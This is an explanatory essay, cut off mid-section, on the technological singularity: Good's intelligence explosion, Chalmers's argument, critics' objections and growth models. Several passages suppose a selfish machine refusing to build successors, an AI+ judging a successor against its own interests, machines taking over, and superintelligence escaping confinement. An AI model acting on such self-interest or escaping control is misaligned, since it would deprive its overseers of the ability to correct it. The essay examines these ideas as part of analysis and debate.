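# The technological singularity and the case for controlling artificial superintelligence

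## What the singularity and superintelligence mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation builds a more capable one, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and human history breaks with its past. This rapid improvement is called an intelligence explosion. It would produce a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in virtually every intellectual domain. Many who take the idea seriously argue that a superintelligence would differ from every earlier technology, so people should work out how to control one before anyone builds it. Critics doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen, that its result would be so different, or that the proposed controls would work.

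### Good's machine and its condition

The idea in its modern form comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first such machine, on the condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

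Writers who retell the passage often drop the condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained about this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ended his quotation of Good just before the condition, and a page of Good's sayings at organism.earth also leaves it out. Without the condition, the passage is a forecast about growth, and readers don't learn that everything Good promised depends on how the machine behaves.

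Barrat took Good's condition to mean that people will not know how to control such a machine and will have to learn how from the machine itself. But a machine would give honest advice on how to control it only if it were already cooperative. It therefore has to be somewhat docile before it can help, and only its designers could have made it so.

In a 1959 passage reprinted in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, Good foresaw the same "explosion". He thought it might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how the explosion could come about. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably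 match a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science at that point, meaning far faster than science had ever moved.

Good recognized that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The later term "recursive self-improvement" covers both AI systems that rebuild themselves and those that design successors. In either case, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Good also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would get machines that were superb at retrieving information and could translate languages and write rather uninspired music and poetry.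 He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

Good's essay on the ultraintelligent machine opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But in a short autobiography he wrote for a computing award in 1998, he suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". According to Barrat, who obtained a copy, Good had come to believe that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

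### How the word "singularity" came in

Good never used the word "singularity", which first appeared in this connection in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, and the metaphor would have come easily to both men. But the only record of the conversation is one sentence of paraphrase by Ulam, who did not mention thinking machines.

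Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in lectures he gave in 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines more complex than themselves, so the process might become explosive. Good's idea was about intelligence rather than complexity.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to superhuman minds, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a widely read essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the event by its cause, technology's creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways this might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the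 human brain. He took von Neumann's remark to be about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that the name draws on two analogies. In mathematics, some regularity breaks down at a singularity, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, the rules change there, which makes it harder to know what lies beyond.

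The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word "singularity" its most popular meaning. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on a trend in which, by his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure counts each decade at the rate reached by its end; compounding smoothly gives about 15,000. He also expected people to merge with their machines until no distinction remained between them.

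Kurzweil's definition does not require a machine to design its successor, which is Good's entire mechanism. Kurzweil stated that growth rates will "still be finite", however steep the curve looks to people living through it. He quoted the sentence about von Neumann that Vinge had quoted, and used it to support acceleration in general.

### Which singularity

Chalmers sorted these usages into three senses. In the loose sense, "singularity" refers to any situation in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense, which Chalmers regarded as the core one, is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion in this moderate sense, together with the break in human history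 it would cause.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on controlling superintelligence, divided thinking about the singularity into three schools according to their arguments. Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace ahead | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
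| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do, so the future after them is wholly unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the climb is rapid |

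The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that the future after that arrival is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should speed up sharply once the minds doing the research run on transistors instead of neurons.

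The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of these. Its standard illustration is that predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing as well as it does. Yet a spectator who could not predict any of its moves could still have predicted that it would beat most opponents. Similarly, someone may be unable to foresee a superintelligence's methods but still have reasonable expectations about the outcome. Arguments for preparing controls require at least that much foresight.

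The different senses of "singularity" also matter in current disputes. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is close to Kurzweil's usage, and it leaves open whether Good's intelligence explosion has begun.

### Levels of machine intelligence

An explosion needs a starting level and a finishing level, and Chalmers defined three points on the way:

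- Human-level AI, which he writes simply as "AI", is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Greater-than-human AI, or "AI+", is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Superintelligence, or "AI++", is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Good's ultraintelligent machine sits near the top of this ladder, because it already far surpasses every human when it starts designing better machines. In Chalmers's version, a machine only slightly better than the best human designer can start the process, which ends in superintelligence.

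Chalmers's levels of machine intelligence rest on simplifying assumptions that he stated openly. He assumed that intelligence exists and that one scale can compare any two systems, while granting that someone might deny both. Nobody has built that scale, so defining superintelligence as at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse gives only a rough idea of the gap. He also judged intelligence wholly by behaviour. Some philosophers hold that a machine could act intelligently without understanding or experiencing anything, but Chalmers could set that dispute aside because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

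### Getting faster and getting smarter

By Chalmers's definition, a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might gain no human insight even if it were sped up enough to live through a thousand years. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind.

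A speed explosion is a runaway in speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose the speed of computers doubles with every two years of research work. Once human-level AI systems do that research, the first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes one calendar year, the next round takes six months, and so on:

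2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round also makes the machines 10% more intelligent, as Chalmers supposed to combine the speed and intelligence explosions, then after ten rounds they are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. All the remaining rounds would have to take place in the next day and a half. This is a singularity in the strict sense. Chalmers immediately noted that physics forbids it, but argued that the process might still continue until it neared physical limits, which probably lie far above the human brain's capacities. The four-year total also assumes that every round takes the same two years of thought. If the thought required grows fast enough from round to round, the total time has no finite limit.

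Either explosion could happen without the other. Chips might get faster without any gain in the quality of thought, and machines might design cleverer successors on hardware of constant speed. More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classified explosions by what AI has to improve for the process to sustain itself: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. He had hopes for a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

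### Early dates

Most of the pioneers put dates on their forecasts, though the events they were dating differ.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | A machine that can design its successor, then explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
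| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity | 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 |

Good offered 1978 as a guess, "for what it is worth". In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected strong AI around 2029, slightly earlier than the date Chalmers reports for him. Yudkowsky later marked the web page with his 1996 estimate as obsolete and stopped endorsing it. He had extrapolated hardware trends, which Chalmers thought were a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right software. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

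Good's two dates and Yudkowsky's have passed without the event, while the windows Vinge and Kurzweil gave are still open. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote a book on superintelligence, argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that failed predictions don't justify concluding that AI will never arrive. That seems right, though the failures count against the methods behind them and against confident dates in general. As of December 2026, AI systems can work through programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day or longer, and they have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing part of the research there, so people can now observe what the first step of Good's argument describes.

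### The argument in four steps

Chalmers recommended laying out speculative arguments premise by premise, so that opponents can see exactly what they have to deny. The case for controlling superintelligence follows in that form.

1. Machines improve machines. Once AI systems can do the work of designing AI systems, each generation can help to make a more capable one.
2. The result surpasses us. The improvements continue far enough to produce superintelligence, which requires, among other things, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.
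3. The result is unlike earlier technologies. Vinge wrote that a machine of Good's kind would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.
4. Control must therefore come first. People could not count on correcting their mistakes afterwards, so they need control mechanisms, meaning ways to keep an AI system's conduct within limits that people set, before a superintelligence exists.

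A person can accept the earlier steps without accepting the fourth, which also assumes that control is possible. Kurzweil wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", and he expected people to merge with it. Vinge thought that neither prohibition nor confinement would work, and that people could only influence the conditions under which the change begins. Good had left it to the machine to explain how to control it.

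## The argument from self-improvement to superintelligence

The most careful account of how self-improving machines would lead to superintelligence is the one Chalmers gave in 2010. It has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI (AI+) soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be superintelligence (AI++) soon after, absent defeaters.

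Together, Chalmers's premises imply that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these generous periods so that the argument would not depend on any forecaster's dates.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers defines the term this narrowly because, if it covered anything that might prevent a singularity, it would be trivial to conclude that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters. The conclusion still depends on there being no defeaters, so a treaty that kept everyone from building AI+ would not refute the argument.

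### Reaching the human level

The main argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. People should therefore eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Such an emulation would be a human-level AI. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had denied that a computer program could match human thought. Chalmers replied that the premise does not require an ordinary program. If the brain relies on a quantum process that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that relies on it too. The remaining objection is that something non-physical, which engineers cannot copy, steers the brain. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not consider the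 matter settled.

This premise drew heavy criticism in 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium on the paper. The guest editor, Awret (2012), reports in *Introduction* that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, and that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that it is inseparable from its surroundings. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate physical processes as closely as the argument requires. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers said that an emulation could include a body and an environment. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells, another century for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates. Even so, a critic has to maintain that emulation will still be impossible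 around 2300, which is much harder than doubting it for 2040.

The second supporting argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that anyone asking how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Its evolution here is therefore little evidence of how hard it was. Species that evolved intelligence separately, such as octopuses, provide some of the missing evidence. Chalmers accepted most of this and gave evolution a secondary role.

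Developers have instead built today's systems by machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possibility. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) remarks that it is now very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do in the near future. The record of these systems supports the equivalence premise better than either of the original arguments does, because the systems already exist.

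### Going past it

The case for extension depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, improving the method will soon produce AI+. But the method that produces human-level AI may not be extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers observed that getting better at it would not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a flawless copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original.

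Brain emulation therefore best supports the first premise but offers little support for the second. Chalmers suggested that emulated brains, run very fast or in large numbers, could speed up the search for an extendible method. The problem hardly arises for machine learning, where engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

One objection is that human beings are already at a limit. Perhaps no mind can be more intelligent than a human one, or human intelligence is a local peak with no easy path upward, or people can make minds as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers granted that all of these are possible but found none of them very plausible. It would be quite a coincidence if the limit fell exactly at the human level.

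Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit. According to Awret, he also argued that hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably and not along a smooth path. Chalmers answered that extension needs only a small, finite improvement, from the human level to slightly above it. This is a good answer for the second premise, but it means that nearly all of the distance to superintelligence has to come from the third.

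### From slightly above to far above

The amplification premise restates Good's argument as an induction over generations. The first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. Chalmers claims that this system and each of its successors can create a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If so, the successors eventually pass any given level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

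AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it should be able to design something better than anything AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ should be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later system.

This reasoning assumes that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Without that assumption, smarter designers could still build smarter machines, but each improvement might be smaller than the last. Compound arithmetic shows how much depends on this assumption. The table starts from a human-level designer with an intelligence of 1 and a first gain of 10%.

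| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | about 13,800 | none |
| 10%, then each gain 5% smaller than the one before | 2.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.3 | 1.7 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% (halving each time) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Chalmers suggested, purely as an example, that superintelligence might take 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation reaches that level. If the gain starts at 10% and halves each generation, which is his own illustration of diminishing returns, intelligence levels off at about 1.2 times the human level, with most of the increase coming from the first two generations. If the gain shrinks by only 5% each generation, the limit is seven times the human level. If the gain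 is 10% divided by the generation number, growth never stops, but reaching 100 times the human level would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. A sceptic about amplification therefore doesn't have to believe that intelligence has a ceiling.

McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, because each step must be at least δ. The reply shows that the argument is valid, but a definition can't ensure that actual improvements are that large. The premise would be false if they shrank as McDermott described.

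The philosopher and logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. His argument relied on a result from computability theory: an ordinary computer cannot, using only its own resources, turn itself into a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, in which case a machine in that class could be far more intelligent than Einstein.

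The thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations, and 49 are enough in the steady case above. It could also apply to just one class of systems, as long as each system can build the next one in the class.

It is harder to say what "10% more intelligent" means. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's skill, is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially.

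The same thing can happen to the proportionality thesis. Suppose successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test of intelligence, a steady gain of 100%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, their scores would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains would be 100%, 50% and 33%, shrinking as in the table's third row. Returns are constant on the first scale and diminish on the second, though the machines are identical. Chalmers knew that rescaling could break his argument and restricted it to measures that agree well enough with intuition. But intuition gives little guidance on whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another or one step ahead of it.

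### The version without intelligence

Chalmers also gave a version that drops intelligence altogether and relies on two specific abilities.

- G is a self-amplifying capacity: people can create systems with more of it than they have themselves, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- H is a correlated capacity that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. For any level of H, some level of G is enough to produce it.

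If people can build a system with 10% more G than they have, that system can build one with at least 10% more again. Absent defeaters, G then explodes, and H rises with it. H need not rise in proportion to G. If a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G, it would take 73 generations at 10% more G per generation, instead of the 49 needed if the two rose in proportion. A system with G need not even have H itself, provided that it can create systems that do. For instance, a brilliant designer of machines may not be happy but might be able to build machines that are.

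G is special because it feeds back into itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with a definition of recursive self-improvement that draws the same distinction, since it requires a system to expand its capacity to improve and not just do its tasks better. A translation program that only gets better at translating has no G in this sense.

Programming ability is the natural candidate for G, and Chalmers himself used it as an example, with a particular reasoning ability as H. This can be checked against the AI systems of 2026. Conitzer describes systems that succeed at both programming and mathematical challenges and write research papers from scratch, though people often find the papers hard to follow. So other important abilities have improved along with programming.

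That does not show that better programming improved the other abilities. Ord notes that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries many answers and an automatic check identifies the ones that succeeded. Programs can be tested and many mathematical answers can be checked, so developers could train both abilities this way. Ord thinks performance may level off where no clean check exists, even with unlimited computing power. The hard-to-read papers are weak evidence for this, since nobody has a simple test for clear prose. Systems that program well might also help invent better training for the abilities that lag, which would be the indirect link between G and H that the argument allows.

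The other question about programming is whether it amplifies itself. Conitzer tried the simplest experiment available to an ordinary user and asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did this from a single prompt with little detail. When he then asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several kinds, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the one that had made it.

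In the terms of the argument, the system created something with less G than it had. The obvious reason is that a capable language model needs far more computing power than a company gives one customer. If this shortage is just an unfavourable circumstance, it counts as a defeater, and the system may already have the required ability. But the condition for an explosion fails if a system that can design a better model without the means to train it lacks that ability. Chalmers conceded that resource limits could be classed either way and thought the choice would not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for interpreting this experiment. Conitzer concludes that today's AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, and that it remains unclear whether a system could create a significantly more capable successor entirely on its own.

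### Three places where it could fail

An intelligence explosion requires a self-amplifying capacity, a correlation between that capacity and other important ones, and systems that actually use their capacities. Chalmers calls the obstacles to these three conditions structural, correlational and manifestational, respectively.

Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself far enough to produce superintelligence. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain in intelligence beyond that may lead to a smaller one. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle. He argued against an upper limit near the human level because evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the maximum. He also doubted that self-improvement would stall at a design that no small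 change could improve, because designers can jump to a promising design that is very different.

This answer doesn't address some limits that Ord lists. The best possible neural network might fall well short of the best possible intelligence, the best silicon chip might fall well short of what physics allows, and data on some subjects might be missing. An explosion could hit one of these limits far below the top of the range, and might end above the human level but below what Chalmers meant by superintelligence.

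If there is a correlation obstacle, G grows explosively but few other capacities do. Programming ability might increase greatly without any gain in the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Conitzer attended a working group on self-improvement in October 2026 and thought that its members had very different outcomes in mind. In the most limited outcome, AI would hack systems and prove theorems far more easily but have little effect outside the digital world. In the next, it would run factories and robots but still reason in ways people could follow. In the most extreme, it would act on concepts that people could not grasp at all. He did not know how anyone would argue for one of these over the others, so the extent of the correlation is as open as it was in 2010, when Chalmers called it a substantive question.

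Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Some come from circumstances, such as disasters or shortages of energy and money. Others come from motives. For example, people may refuse to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor is against its interests. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. Awret reports that in the symposium, McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck considered structural obstacles more likely.

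Human unwillingness may not last. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about this, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. He also noted that a single AI+ strongly motivated to create greater ones might be enough to bring them about if it came first, though other AI+ systems might be able to hold back a later one.

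### Turing and the average human

Chalmers offered little direct support for the proportionality thesis. He expected a 10% gain in intelligence-related capacities to bring breakthroughs that would make the next gain larger than 10%. His one example was that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average human's, yet this seemed to explain why one could design a computer and the other "nothing of importance".

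In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two objections. First, the example covers only a single moment. Sceptics can agree that returns were high at some moment and still deny that they stay high through a long run of self-improvement. Second, the moment is a favourable one, because in the earliest days of computing nobody had yet used up the easy ideas or run into the bottlenecks that slow a mature field.

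The second objection is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence does not guarantee the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad shows that the example still fails if we move to the G and H version and speak only of design ability. It is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements suggest that he was far better at design than the average person, not just slightly better.

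Both objections seem right about the example, but they leave the thesis unsupported without showing that it is false. The second is also weaker against a newer example, AI systems that do design work. Researchers can now study whether better designers produce proportionately better designers, and the answer will depend partly on whether ideas for improving AI get harder to find.

Chalmers's 2012 reply predates Thorstad's paper by more than a decade, so it can answer him only in part. In it, Chalmers writes that the success of the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander came close to doing so, arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Chalmers offers no new example in the reply to replace Turing.

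Chalmers's 2012 reply includes a parody that makes the problem clearer. A teacher in a Berkeley audience had proposed a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher, can therefore teach even better teachers, and so sets off a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would presumably stop the process anyway. Chalmers said that a defender could argue that AI design differs on these points. It plausibly differs on the second, because designers of machines can change the hardware. But the parody shows that proportionality has to be established separately for each activity, and the reply does not establish it for AI design.

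The better defence in the reply does not depend on the thesis. Even if machines got no smarter than AI+, they could become faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He thought its intelligence would exceed ours at least as much as a human's exceeds a dog's, if not a mouse's. Such a being would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. He did not argue that machines will reach that speed, and on his 2010 definition speed alone adds nothing to intelligence. The defence therefore leads to something close to superintelligence in its effects, which may be enough for anyone worried about control.

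The value of running many copies of an AI researcher is also disputed. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) answer recent sceptics by separating a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that running two copies of an AI system is nothing like hiring two researchers, because the copies share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava could retrain and have new ideas of their own, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to settle for ever weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "literal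 groupthink factory".

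## When self-improvement would run away

Chalmers counts generations of machines, and 49 generations of 10% gains could take a decade or a thousand years. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how long the gains take, so researchers write equations for the speed of progress. The only notation these need beyond school algebra is dA/dt, the speed at which a quantity A is changing at a given moment, for example in units per month.

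### Design effort and recalcitrance

The best-known formula comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad examines closely:

speed of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Design effort is the amount of work put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that work. Recalcitrance is the design effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If designers put in 10 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes 5, intelligence rises by 2 units a month.

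Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. How its intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance.

- If recalcitrance is constant, the speed is proportional to I. A machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, but it also has twice as far to go to its next doubling. Every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
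- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed is proportional to I². A machine twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, all the others together take another 12, and the curve heads for infinity at month 24. Mathematicians call the vertical line at that date a vertical asymptote.

In Bostrom's own version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months, so nearly all the growth comes in the last few days. Those figures fit a model in which human designers' effort stays constant and the machine's effort starts out equal to theirs.

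This argument depends on recalcitrance falling, and Bostrom supported that assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He asked readers to imagine a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, which he took to be about the historical rate once software advances are included. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity must fall in inverse proportion to the system's power.

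Thorstad objects that Bostrom misread the record in two ways. First, transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it is implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Second, research effort was not constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

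The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over that period, while effort grew 18-fold, so adding one transistor to a chip took about 165,000 times less effort at the end than at the start. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom supposed. Correcting his formula changes the speed from I² to about I¹·⁸, and growth at that speed still has a vertical asymptote.

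The strongest objection is that transistors are not intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling that found exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence rises by equal steps and each step takes more effort than the last, recalcitrance is rising, as he says.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

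Ord writes the general form of these models as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of an AI system's capability and k is a constant. Bostrom's two cases are r = 1 and r = 2. When A doubles, the speed goes up by a factor of 2^r and the distance to the next doubling goes up by a factor of 2, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If r is below 1, they keep getting longer.

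Economists derive r from a theory of research. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make it only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
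- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed team could improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.3, the team's percentage rate falls by about 19% each time the technology doubles.

If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth cannot even stay exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to the rising number of researchers.

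AI research can supply its own researchers. Let A stand for how efficiently AI researchers run, and suppose the computing power available to them stays fixed. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting that into Jones's equation multiplies A^λ by A^(1−β), and the exponent becomes

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away in this model only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers each improvement supplies outweigh the greater difficulty of the next improvement. The table gives results for λ = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

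| β | r | First five doublings (months) | Time to grow 32-fold | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months | month 41 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months | never |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months | never |

In the top row, each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.74. Harder ideas slow it by a factor of 1.23, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.41. In the bottom row, ideas get harder so quickly that they slow research by a factor of 2.46 at each doubling, and the growth rate falls by nearly a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the bottom case as fizzling out and the middle one as a knife-edge, because it requires λ and β to match exactly.

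Ord notes that A measures efficiency here, so AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Solomonoff (1985) gave an older reason to think the model is too pessimistic. In an afterthought in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he suggested that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other. That amounts to a λ above 1, which the economists' models rule out. Solomonoff offered this as an intuition, without data.

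### What else research needs

The rule that λ must exceed β assumes that more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of anything else. Several papers drop that assumption.

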